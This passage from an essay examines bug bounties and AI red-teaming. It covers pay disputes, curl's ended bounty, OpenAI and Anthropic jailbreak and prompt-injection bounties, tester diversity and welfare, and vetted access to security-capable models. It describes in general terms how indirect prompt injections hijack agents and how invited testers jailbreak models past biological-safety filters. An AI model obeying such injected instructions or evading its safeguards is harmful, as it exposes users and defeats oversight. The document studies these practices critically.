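Suppose the travel company with the booking chatbot starts a bounty, and Leila, a bounty hunter, suspects that its website will show one customer's invoices to another. She reads the rules first, because they limit how she may check. If the company has copied the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty, she may not break into anyone else's account, trick an employee or flood the service with traffic. So she opens two accounts of her own and uses one to read the other's invoice.

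She then writes a report with steps to repeat what she did and a working demonstration. She would probably send it through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) describes these firms as intermediaries that connect independent researchers with clients and make money from that position.

Next comes triage, in which somebody checks whether the flaw is real, in scope, serious and new. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, so if another hunter reported it on Monday, Leila gets nothing for reporting it on Tuesday. She usually can't see the earlier report and has to take the company's word that it exists. A company may also treat a whole class of flaws as already known. Anthropic warns in its rules that it is working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming assistant,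 and will probably close new reports of them as duplicates.

If Leila is the first to report the flaw, the company decides how much to pay her. OpenAI's security bounty programme starts from Bugcrowd's standard severity ratings, but the company can change the rating and the reward at its "sole discretion". It promises a detailed explanation if it lowers a rating. Under an earlier version of its rules, OpenAI offered between $200 and $6,500 for most flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones. By March 2026, the programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in nearly three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

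Publication is the last step and may never happen. OpenAI's rules require hunters to keep the details confidential until its security team releases them, which the team aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic's rules require hunters to wait for its written confirmation. Project Zero's 90 days are a deadline for the vendor, while OpenAI's are only a target it sets for itself. If the travel company used OpenAI's wording and stayed silent on day 91, Leila would have to keep waiting or break the rules her safe harbor depends on.

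Some of this discretion is hard to avoid, since the company knows its systems best and is spending its own money. A company that often cheated hunters would also lose the good ones. But under rules like these, Leila can't appeal to anyone outside the company, and Anthropic reserves the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith.

### The 2009 protest against free bugs

Researchers had to campaign to be paid for the bugs they found. MIT's early programmers left their tools in a drawer for anyone to take, and Bugtraq's subscribers gave away their findings for recognition. In March 2009, at the CanSecWest security conference, the well-known bug finders Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov announced that they would mostly stop giving vulnerabilities to vendors without payment. They called their campaign "No more free bugs".

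They argued mainly that bugs already had a price. Miller had won cash at the conference's hacking contest, which paid $5,000 for each bug. In Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*, he estimated that another contestant could easily have sold his Internet Explorer flaw for $50,000. Other researchers said that reliable attacks on such widely used software could sell for up to $100,000. Companies paid their own staff to look for bugs, so Miller saw no reason for outsiders to do the same work for free.

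Dai Zovi added that reporting a bug could get a researcher threatened, sued or jailed, and that vendors expected good manners from researchers without promising anything in return. He also thought vendors were cheating their paying customers by relying on volunteers instead of spending money to find flaws themselves. Bounties later addressed the complaints about both legal risk and pay.

Threatpost suggested that a researcher whose vendor wouldn't pay could try a government agency or another buyer. A buyer who wants to use a flaw will pay more if nobody fixes it, so part of the $100,000 may have been payment for leaving users exposed. This weakens the price argument. A vendor could reasonably refuse to match the $100,000, though it would still owe the finder something for the work.

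Users also bore the risk of the protest while flaws went unreported. Miller had told an interviewer that he hadn't reported a flaw in Apple's Safari browser because he never gave up free bugs. SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)* compared the campaign with the Anti-Security movement, and quoted a researcher at the security company Sophos who called Miller "breathtakingly cavalier" about the safety of his data. Responding to similar criticism on a mailing list, Miller said he supported responsible disclosure and only wanted companies to reward the people who did it. He argued that more researchers would then look for bugs, making the public safer. The Anti-Security movement, by contrast, opposed publication even when somebody was willing to pay.

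In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, posted to the same list, Miller (2009) urged colleagues to put the campaign's logo on their conference slides. The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska asked how anyone would legally make a reasonable living from bugs. Miller answered that he would be happy to see researchers get any money at all, and suggested that large vendors pay into a common fund, perhaps held at CERT. Rutkowska saw no reason why vendors should start paying just because the reports stopped.

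By 2022, Google, the US Department of Defense, Starbucks and hundreds of other organisations were running bounties, according to an event page from SIWPS, an institute at Columbia University, though this doesn't show that the protest persuaded them. The Internet Bug Bounty became a version of the fund Miller had proposed, pooling donations to reward people who found flaws in free software.

### Paying by the bug

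Bug bounty hunters won pay but did not become employees. *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022) draws on more than 40 interviews, including some with bounty hunters, and describes the hunters as gig workers. Its abstract, quoted in the blog post *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace* (2022), calls the work piecework. Hackers told Ellis and Stevens that companies were willing to use a diverse workforce without giving it the job security and access that their core security staff had.

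Bounties are piecework, so the hunter bears the financial risk. If Leila spends three weeks on the travel company's website and finds nothing, the company has had three weeks of free testing. If she tells the company, it also learns that one competent person couldn't get in. A salaried tester would have earned wages for the same work. Leila also loses out if somebody else reports a flaw first or the company decides that it is less serious than she thought.

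Payouts from the bug bounty for curl, a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on, give a rough idea of what hunters earn. In nearly seven years, the bounty paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. For most of that time, somewhat more than 15% of reports were real. At that rate, the average report earned about $170, regardless of the hours spent on it. Skilled hunters did better than this average, which includes many hopeless reports, and commercial bounties may pay far more. But making a living at curl's rates would take dozens of confirmed flaws a year, and curl confirmed about 13 a year from all hunters combined.

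Figures like these don't show why people do the work or what they dislike about it. *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) makes the same criticism of earlier bounty research that relied on programmes' own records of reports and payments. Interviews such as those of Ellis and Stevens help to fill that gap. They are good evidence that some hunters feel insecure, but forty interviews can't show how common the feeling is. Some hunters have a salary elsewhere and treat bounties as a paid hobby.

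### Which AI flaws earn a reward

Hunters can learn from a bounty's scope what the company will pay for and which testing it regards as legitimate. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty, and used a heading in capitals to tell readers to stop and not skim. The company argued that problems with a model's behaviour "do not fit well" in a bounty because they are not separate bugs that somebody can directly fix. It asked people to report them through another form, without payment.

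OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for some of the flaws that its security programme had rejected. It mainly covers agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing or sending messages. It pays for indirect prompt injections that make a user's agent do something harmful or leak private information. It also covers agents that perform forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, and other harmful agent actions if the harm is plausible and material.

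Reports in the remaining categories protect OpenAI at least as much as the public. These categories include outputs that reveal proprietary information about how OpenAI's models reason, and ways for users to evade a suspension or ban. Calling all of these "safety" issues stretches the term, though a company may well want to pay for such reports.

OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents to work at least half the time. A threshold makes sense because the people doing triage have limited time to reproduce each attack. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts a hunter should make, and a small number can give a misleading result. In ten attempts, an attack that works 60% of the time will fall short of five successes about one time in six, while one that works 40% of the time will reach five more than a third of the time.

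An attack that fails more than half the time can still do harm. If a web page hijacks an agent on one visit in five, and each visit is independent, a user whose agent visits five times has a 67% chance of at least one hijacking. An attacker could also put the same text on thousands of pages. The rule is therefore more useful for managing OpenAI's workload than for measuring danger.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that hunters may attack only test accounts they own, and that a flaw qualifies only if an attacker could abuse it and it has a clear remedy. OpenAI won't pay for what it calls general product improvements, but it may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

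Ewa, who found that chatbots recommended higher deposits for tenants with Polish surnames, would very likely earn nothing from OpenAI's bounty. Her finding involves no attacker and no specific fix, and even the worst of her three chatbots gave the biased answer well under half the time. The bias may still have cost more people money than a hijacked agent has. According to SIWPS, Facebook and Twitter had run pilots that extended bounties to a wider set of social harms, so bounties can cover findings like hers, though OpenAI has chosen a narrower scope.

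The public programme excludes jailbreaks too. OpenAI's example is a jailbreak that only makes a model rude or produces information anyone could find with a search engine. The limerick about lost luggage would be one of these, and few people would expect a company to pay for it.

OpenAI runs separate, private bounty campaigns for jailbreaks that might help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions about biological dangers, each in a new chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited testers from a vetted list and reviewed applications from others. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

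An invited jailbreaker may earn $50,000 for work that would break the rules if someone did it without an invitation. This is defensible, because the company knows who she is and can watch what she does with the answers. It also means that whether she counts as a legitimate tester depends on her application as well as her conduct.

### What a tester may say about a jailbreak

Anthropic's bug bounty programme on HackerOne pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to the company's biological questions (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). Accepted testers get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the current filters. Anthropic sets the reward using its own grading scheme, based on its "sole criteria and discretion".

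Testers for both companies must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic lets testers reveal that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one the company has already dealt with. They may not describe the questions, the filters or the models, or name other testers. Anthropic may keep, share or publish whatever they submit. These terms are much stricter than those of Anthropic's security bounty, where hunters can normally expect to publish their findings eventually.

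There are good reasons to keep a dangerous jailbreak secret. OpenAI's policy on software vulnerabilities gives the usual one, that secrecy can protect users until there is a fix or an adequate mitigation. For a website bug, that reason no longer applies once the repair is ready. But a "resolved" jailbreak can still help a would-be poisoner, who may reword it to get past the new filter or try it on another company's model. The test questions should also stay secret, because a published list would reveal which knowledge the company considers most dangerous, and a developer could train a model to refuse those questions and little else.

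The objection is that the agreements also hide how well the safeguards work. Suppose 100 testers attack a filter and 30 get through. Anyone deciding how far to trust the model would want to know that. But under terms like Anthropic's, a tester can say that she took part and apparently can't say whether she succeeded. The company can publish the result or withhold it until it has a better one. Stevens, summarising *Bounty Everything*, complains of an industry that "encloses flaws", a phrase that suggests the fencing-off of common land. Pliny and his collaborator made a similar complaint when they turned down work whose data they couldn't publish.

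Companies have strong reasons to keep the prompts and answers secret, but those reasons don't apply to the results. A company could report how many people took part, how many succeeded, how long the repair took and, in general terms, how much the model revealed. This information would help outsiders compare developers and would be of little use to an attacker. Testers could also keep the right to confirm or dispute the report, which wouldn't harm an honest company.

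OpenAI promised the full $25,000 only to the first complete success, so a tester who came second might receive a smaller award or nothing, and still couldn't publish her method. Bugtraq's contributors weren't paid either, but they could list their findings on a CV.

### The end of curl's bounty

Bug bounties depend on courtesy as well as rules. Hunters expect companies to read reports promptly and pay fairly, and companies expect hunters to check that a flaw is real before reporting it. Language models made that check easy to skip, because someone who understood nothing about the software could now produce a convincing report in minutes.

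Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) why he and the other maintainers were stopping all rewards for bug reports on 31 January. The share of reports that were real had fallen from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, he wrote. He blamed "AI slop", his term for careless machine-made reports, along with worse work by humans and reporters who would argue endlessly that a trivial bug was critical but wouldn't help fix it. He said that disproving the reports took time and hampered the maintainers' "will to live".

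Stenberg had tried the usual ways of enforcing a norm. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he added a form asking whether reporters had used AI, and that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough, because it has little effect on strangers with disposable names. He also rejected an entry fee, partly because it would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

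Money was a plausible cause, but other free software projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no comparable rise in reports. In the month after curl ended its rewards, it received only eight reports, one of which was real. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, at the same time, so this doesn't settle whether money was the cause.

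Stenberg wanted to publish every report once the team had handled it, including the wrong ones, but GitHub had no way to do that. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without bounties. Stenberg wrote that new reports came in at once, as if people had been waiting for the inbox to reopen. The earlier lull was therefore partly due to the move to GitHub.

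By 11 April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, although nobody was paying for them. Stenberg now rated their quality as high, even though AI had helped to write most of them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, he says that slop has practically disappeared since the spring, and that accurate reports in huge numbers are a harder problem. Better AI tools probably did more than the loss of the bounty to improve the reports. Ending the bounty also didn't drive away useful reporters, though its defenders might have feared it would. Partway through 2026, Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed that year, nearly as many as in the whole life of the bounty.

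The flood also affected the funders of bounties. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March. It had spent 80% of its rewards on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and it said that AI-assisted research was changing the balance between finding and fixing. Node.js, which had relied on the fund since 2016, then paused its own bounty. Miller had wanted to pay for discovery because it was slow, expert work. Once AI can do much of that work, volunteers who write the fixes may have a stronger claim to the money.

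Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest. From 26 October, they asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, before a fix existed, so that more people could help. Only severe flaws stay private. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to use the lesser flaws, and says he sees no way to avoid it. The project once paid for private reports, but has gone back to something close to Bugtraq, mainly because it has too few people to do the work.

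He has also tried to write down the etiquette that was lost in the flood. A reporter may use AI to find a flaw, but she should begin her report by explaining the problem in a few sentences of her own, because if she can't, she doesn't understand it well enough to report it. She should include a way to reproduce the flaw and suggest a fix if she can. If she has several findings, she should ask how the project would like to receive them.

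Large companies need the same advice. Anthropic offers a scanning service to free software projects, and curl had asked to join. In November, the service sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. They confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. Stenberg may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial. In September, however, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years.

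## Who takes part in testing and who is kept out

Curl's maintainers can check a bug report without knowing anything about the sender. If the steps in the report work, the flaw is real. Bug reports are therefore good evidence for an old boast, which Levy found at MIT and The Mentor repeated in 1986, that hackers judge people only by their skill. But the maintainers can judge only people who send reports, and someone who never learned how to look for flaws, or who gave up after an unpleasant evening with a local hacker group, doesn't send one.

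*Vulnerability Discovery for All* (Fulton, Katcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Bugcrowd surveyed 3,493 hackers on its platform, 94% were men and 90% were white or Asian. These figures don't show that anyone behaved unfairly, because women and people of other races may prefer other work. Interviews and surveys about how people got into the field, and what nearly stopped them, are more informative.

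### Entry without a degree

Security testing is more open than medicine or law. A beginner can practise for free on websites built for the purpose, or enter "capture the flag" contests, in which players look for planted weaknesses. Of the 16 people Fulton and colleagues interviewed, four had no bachelor's degree, and one of the four rated herself an expert after ten years' experience. *A Survey of Cybersecurity Professionals’ Perceptions and Experiences of Safety and Belonging* (Katcher, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 342 people in the wider security workforce, at least 76 of whom had no bachelor's degree.

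Chatbots opened testing to even more people because they can be attacked in ordinary English. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people from different backgrounds attempted jailbreaks. People with no training in computing could succeed, although those who claimed to know more about jailbreaking tended to do better.

The 28 jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023 varied widely in education. Eight had doctorates, two had gone no further than high school, and one had dropped out of community college. But 24 were men, so removing the need for a qualification had evidently not been enough to bring in many people of other genders.

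### Unpaid study and a friend in the trade

In the first half of 2021, Fulton and colleagues interviewed people in North America and Europe who considered themselves members of a marginalised group, most of them women. In interviews of about an hour, participants described what had helped and hindered them at each stage of their careers. The researchers recruited through hacker organisations and social media, and asked for a CV or professional page as proof of experience. Everyone they interviewed had already entered the field, so the study probably understates the obstacles.

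Five of the 16 said they had to learn in their own time, and five mentioned the high cost of training. One man described studying on Friday nights while everyone else was at the bar. A woman who wanted to return to computing spent eight years in a logistics job because her family needed the money. White men face these obstacles too, as Fulton and colleagues acknowledge, but they are harder to overcome for people who earn less or who spend their evenings looking after children.

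Beginners often get frustrated and quit despite the free teaching materials online. This problem led Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, in *I’m trying to learn. . . and I’m shooting myself in the foot*, to watch 37 beginners work on 51 vulnerable programs. One woman interviewed by Fulton and colleagues entered a capture-the-flag contest knowing only the outdoor game of that name, and the instructions began with an abbreviation she had never seen.

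Fulton and colleagues report that almost all their interviewees became more confident and more active after meeting their first good mentor. This may overstate the mentor's effect, since people who are already improving probably attract mentors more easily. Still, a mentor's help plausibly matters when the materials are so confusing and a mentor could explain them quickly.

Most of the interviewees found their mentors at work, which doesn't help people who can't get a job. One woman noticed that advertisements for entry-level posts asked for eight years' experience. Others got in through people they already knew. Six first became interested through a relative, including a woman whose father worked in the industry and had her using a keyboard by the age of three or four. Another woman asked a friend to suggest a side project, and he passed her CV to some friends of his. She didn't know at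 the time that the job was vulnerability research. Even without any intent to exclude people, a field that recruits through friends and family will tend to keep bringing in people similar to those already there.

Some experienced hackers take pride in having learned without help. A woman on a security team found that her colleagues wouldn't spend time teaching her, because many of the men had taught themselves and thought she should already know. Another interviewee's mentor encouraged questions, then criticised the interviewee for not working out the answers alone.

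This attitude has some merit, because a tester may spend days on a problem that nobody has solved, and persistence is part of the skill. But a newcomer who is stuck on an abbreviation learns only that nobody will help her, not how to persist with hard problems. Persisting is also harder for some people than for others. Bounty hunters can work for weeks without pay, and an interviewee who needs the money, or who already doubts that she belongs, has more reason to stop.

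Legal risk probably keeps some people out too, although it isn't among the main obstacles that Fulton and colleagues describe. Suppose two students notice that their university's website lets them see other people's marks. One is a citizen whose mother is a lawyer, and the other is studying on a visa and has nobody to ask for free legal advice. The same law on unauthorised access applies to both, but the second student might lose her right to stay in the country even if an investigation ended without charges. She would be sensible to close the browser and say nothing, and interviews with successful hackers would then not include her.

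### Harassment, and the protection of a handle

Eight of Fulton and colleagues' interviewees described sexism that they or someone close to them had experienced. Three described racism, three sexual assault, two transphobia and one homophobia. One man said that when he visited a local hacker group, where he was the only member of a minority, some of the others were openly racist to him. A transgender woman said customers began to question her knowledge after she transitioned. When she demonstrated a technology she had invented, they assumed somebody had taught her how it worked.

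Three interviewees chose usernames that hid their identities, and one said she didn't want people to identify her as female. Hackers claim to judge one another only by skill, and online they may well judge her that way, but she gets that treatment by hiding her gender. Hiding it is also difficult at a conference or in a job interview. Many hackers of the 1990s gave up their handles so that employers would credit them for their work, and a woman who stays anonymous to avoid abuse gives up some of that credit.

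Sixteen interviews can't show how common such treatment is, or whether white men experience it too. The survey by Katcher and colleagues gives better evidence. Its advertisements didn't mention that it would compare groups, and the respondents included 196 men, 128 women and 10 genderqueer people, most of them in the United States. One set of questions measured psychological safety, or how able people feel to ask questions, take risks and admit mistakes. The average score was 65.5, in the bottom quarter of a benchmark drawn from many industries. Men averaged 66.6 and women 64.6, a difference that could be due to chance, and the survey found no clear difference between ethnic groups. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the field makes almost everyone uncomfortable.

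Women reported more severe harassment than men. Katcher and colleagues asked how often people had experienced violence, stereotyping, sexual advances or the publication of their private details, and added the answers into a score out of 12. Women averaged 3.2 and men 2.8. After allowing for other factors, Katcher and colleagues estimate that women's scores were 1.2 times as high as men's. The uncertainty range they print for this estimate, 1.6 to 3.0, doesn't include 1.2, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The researchers call severe harassment rare, but 38% of respondents had experienced sexual advances at least once, and 31% had experienced violence.

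The score also measures how often something happened, not how serious it was. A woman who had suffered one assault in her career could answer "rarely" to one question and "never" to the other three, and would score 1 out of 12. A man who often encountered stereotypes about hackers would score 3. The interviews give a better picture of how bad the worst experiences were, and the survey of how widespread the ordinary ones are. Both studies mostly miss people who left.

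Some insiders also fared badly in the survey. People who had taken a programming course in high school felt less safe than the rest, by 5.9 points, and their harassment scores were 1.6 times as high. Early starters like these are admired in hacker folklore. Katcher and colleagues suspect that the places where young people first learn security may be especially rough. If so, some of the damage happens years before an employer can do anything about it.

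Hackers have tried to fix these problems themselves. In the survey, about 40% of women belonged to groups based on identity, such as Women in Cybersecurity, compared with 15% of men. Christina Dunbar-Hester's book *Hacking Diversity* (2020) examines volunteers' efforts to make hackerspaces and free software projects more inclusive. She takes these efforts seriously but doubts that bringing more people into technology can do much about inequalities that begin outside it. For example, the woman who spent eight years in logistics might have liked a friendlier meetup, but she would still have needed money for rent while she retrained.

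### Twelve invitations and four interviews

Inie and colleagues interviewed a group of jailbreakers who were mostly men. They approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. They attribute the imbalance partly to how they found people and partly to the preferences of those they asked. They also suggest that jailbreaking is a form of tinkering, and cite research in which women repeatedly expressed less interest than men in tinkering with technology. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

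The tinkering explanation might account for a shortage of women among jailbreakers, but it can't explain why eight of the twelve turned down an interview, because all twelve were already doing the work. If all twelve had joined the 24 men who took part, a third of the interviewees would not have been men, instead of one in seven. Many men may have refused as well, but Inie and colleagues don't report how many men they approached, so it's unclear whether women were more reluctant.

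The interview format is one possible reason for refusing. The interviewers used recorded video calls and asked participants to share their screens while attacking a model. A woman who uses a handle to hide her gender would have good reason to decline, even if she enjoyed tinkering. The twelve may also have been busy, or tired of requests from researchers who needed more women to interview.

Inie and colleagues may have found so few women to approach because of how they recruited. They started from the most active posters, so they missed anyone who jailbroke models without posting about it. If men mostly recommended men, each round of recommendations would have repeated the imbalance of the one before. Fulton and colleagues' interviewees suggest that some women avoid posting for reasons unrelated to their interests. One said she avoided large online groups because she didn't want to risk being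 unwelcome.

Those interviews also contain plenty of tinkering. Twelve of the 16 came to security through a related interest. One woman had poked around her school's shared drives to see what was there, and another wrote cheats for video games because she was terrible at playing them. But people who don't like tinkering would rarely end up in such a study, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis. Exclusion can also cause a lack of interest, if girls get fewer chances to take machines apart or meet with hostility when they try. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many men refused and ask both men and women why they refused.

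### An open invitation at DEF CON

In August 2023, the organisers of the Generative Red Team event at the DEF CON hacking conference tried to bring in people whom both security and AI companies usually miss. More than 2,000 volunteers tried to make the largest language models produce harmful content. Gillespie and colleagues list specialists, industry red-teamers, security consultants and doctoral students among them. The organisers had also removed enough technical obstacles for novices to take part, including children who couldn't program.

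Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics, has argued that testing models on subjects such as race, gender and class requires people from a range of backgrounds. Gillespie and colleagues think the event showed that organisers can gather a wider range of people than most companies have on their red teams. The attendance partly supports that, but the event took place at a hacking conference, so it was easiest to reach for people who already went to such conferences or could afford the trip. A large attendance also doesn't show that the newcomers found flaws the professionals would have missed.

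Critics worried more about what the volunteers got in return than about who came. Gillespie and colleagues point out that organisers have to negotiate with companies for access to their models, and that those companies decide whether to fix the problems found. They also warn that asking people from marginalised groups to test for prejudice can become exploitative. A volunteer may have to type out, without pay, insults that people have used against her so that a company can improve its product.

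The organisers expected some of the models' answers to upset people, so they had therapists on call. Nobody used them, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help but not ask for it, because they are embarrassed or don't realise they need it. A teenager who has just read something vile about people like her may not want to leave the table in front of everyone to find a therapist.

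*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that the public takes part only after a company has built the system. By then, as Majumdar and colleagues also complain, it is too late to ask whether the company should have built it. The report, for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events. In most exercises, according to the report, the organisers gather some critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results.

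People can't test a model's answers before the model exists, but a company could still ask its customers about its plan for the model. Singh and colleagues want organisers to start from people's everyday experience of harm by AI, early enough to affect the design. They still see some value in the existing events, because people who spend an hour making a chatbot fail learn not to trust it too much. That may be the most useful result for a visitor with no interest in a security career.

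Later exercises vary in how open they are. For a 2024 research workshop, Zhang and colleagues planned to select a varied group of 20 to 30 people from short written applications. They would group participants by expertise, such as fairness or mental health, and give them 45 minutes. People could join by video, so they did not have to travel as they had for DEF CON. But the call went out to academics and practitioners, so it widened the range of professions more than it increased variety in other respects. Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration was open to the public. OpenAI vetted the testers for its 2026 biological bounty, which tends to favour people who already have a reputation.

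### People whose job is to provoke the model

Other people test models for a living, and their conditions depend on who employs them. Permanent employees usually have job security, as Gillespie and colleagues note, but companies are outsourcing more of the work, often overseas, to workers who have fewer legal protections and little chance of a career. When a company divides the work into small pieces and sends it around the world, it is hard to find out who did it and on what terms.

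The outside experts whom AI companies consult may receive reputation, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money. A salaried professor can accept that more easily than a freelancer. Much less is known about what contract workers earn. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few studies, if any, had investigated red-teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the wages reflect the strain of the work.

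The work can be unpleasant. A tester may pose as a trafficker in the morning and as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice in the afternoon. She may have to read what racists write before she can play one convincingly. When she succeeds, the model produces something terrible, which she then has to read and grade. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's early project both provoked the model and assessed its answers for harm.

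Most of the evidence that this injures people comes from content moderation. Moderators who remove violent and abusive posts from social media have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and some have sued their employers. Gillespie and colleagues cite one study that found similar psychological difficulties among moderators, data labellers and red-teamers. The comparison is reasonable, but moderators see real victims, whereas red-teamers mostly see text or pictures that a model has made up, which may be easier to bear. Red-teamers also ask the model for this material, which may make it harder to bear. Nobody yet knows which difference has the larger effect.

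Employers can warn testers about what they may see, let them avoid certain subjects, encourage breaks and monitor their mood. Each measure can fail. A worker with a quota may not dare to take a break, and one who fears losing her contract may not admit that a subject upsets her. Monitoring mood is also a kind of surveillance, and a company that finds that its testers are distressed has created evidence for a lawsuit.

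Studies of moderators suggest that support from people who do the same work is among the most effective remedies for distress. Confidentiality does the most harm when it blocks this support. A non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt and answer may leave a tester unable to tell a friend, or a tester at another company, why she can't sleep. Companies could easily fix this by letting testers talk about how the work affects them, while still forbidding them to reveal how they got round a safeguard.

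Programs already do much of the testing, and automation could spare people more of it. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that it will ever replace human judgement about contentious subjects, and they fear that it will make the remaining workers easier to overlook. If programs handle the routine cases, people may be left with a smaller but worse share of the work, made up of the answers too disturbing or ambiguous for a program to grade.

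### Whether a tester's background changes what she finds

Most arguments for wider participation have two parts. The first is that it's unfair for people to lose the chance of a well-paid security job because of harassment, which doesn't depend on whether they would help find more bugs. The second is that a more varied group will find more flaws. Fulton and colleagues say that many people with varied perspectives are necessary to avoid blind spots, and Katcher and colleagues say much the same. Neither study tested this, since both asked people about their experiences and didn't compare the flaws they found.

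Language is the clearest case where a tester's background matters. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI testing is limited to English. Ewa, who tested three chatbots for bias against tenants with Polish surnames, asked all her questions in English, though some of her charity's tenants would ask in Polish. If a chatbot gives them worse advice than it gives English speakers, or addresses an elderly widow with crude familiarity, a team that reads only English can't notice. A program could translate the questions and answers, but the translation might remove the rudeness. A Polish speaker has an ability that the other testers lack, just as a chemist does when the subject is chemical weapons.

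It is harder to say whether a person's gender, race or class has a similar effect. The best historical evidence comes from social media. Gillespie and colleagues recount that platforms that first relied on their own staff to decide what was harmful often underestimated the abuse of women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual identities. A lack of variety among the staff may explain this, but the companies also had commercial reasons not to look very hard, and some employees may have noticed the abuse but failed to get the company to act.

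The interviews by Inie and colleagues give only weak evidence that women who test models are more likely than men to raise bias against particular groups. Only two of the 28 interviewees are listed as mentioning this harm without prompting, a man and one of the two people who gave their gender as female. If gender made no difference, at least one of the two mentions would still come from a woman about 15% of the time. Another man, who isn't listed as mentioning bias, described a careful way of testing for it. He made a grid of characteristics such as race, age and body type to see where a model was more likely to fail.

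His grid is a good answer to the claim that only people who have suffered from a prejudice can find it, because a methodical tester can check for prejudices that nobody has ever directed at him. But he has to think of a characteristic before he can put it in the grid. *Red teaming LLMs as socio technical practice*, a study of people who build and use sets of test questions, found that their idea of risk led them to overlook the context of a conversation and who the user was. Ewa thought of surnames because of her work with tenants. A tester without that experience could have run the same 200 pairs just as well if somebody had suggested surnames.

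Other claims about background rest on testers' beliefs about themselves. Katcher and colleagues cite interviews with 21 security professionals, some of whom thought that people from minorities might be better at spotting anomalies because they are used to watching out for their own safety. The interviewees could be right, or they could believe this because it is flattering.

A fair test wouldn't be very difficult. An organiser could give the same model and the same number of hours to two equally experienced teams, one whose members have similar backgrounds and one whose members have varied backgrounds. Judges who didn't know which team had sent which report could then count the distinct flaws. The organiser would have to leave the goal open. Players in HackAPrompt, a global jailbreaking contest that Inie and colleagues describe, nearly always had to make a model print the same phrase. In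 a contest like that, people from different backgrounds may find different ways to reach the goal, but they can't point out a harm that the organisers hadn't thought of.

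## Who gets access to AI models for security work

Leila, the bounty hunter, has the travel company's permission to attack its website. A tester in the 1990s would have needed only that permission, because anyone could download a tool like L0phtCrack. If Leila uses a commercial AI model, the model's developer also has to believe she is honest, or its filters may block her requests.

AI developers find it hard to judge who should get access because a repair and an attack can begin with the same request. An engineer who makes baby monitors and a man who wants to spy through them could both give a model the monitor's software and ask where it is weak, and a correct answer would help both. If one of them then asks for a working exploit, the developer still can't tell which one it is. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says testers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous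 without trying to exploit it. In *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, an article on a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) adds that testers also need the exploit to check that a patch works.

Anthropic's ordinary models block most security work beyond routine tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company relaxes these blocks for people it has vetted. OpenAI runs a similar programme.

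### What applicants must prove and what they get

Anthropic began with two access programmes in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, organisations that secure critical software could use Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models for finding and exploiting flaws. Under the Cyber Verification Program, vetted security teams faced fewer blocks on other Claude models. In October, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers.

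Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Under the rules in force in early December in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Leila would need a paid plan, a government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of her work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities might qualify.

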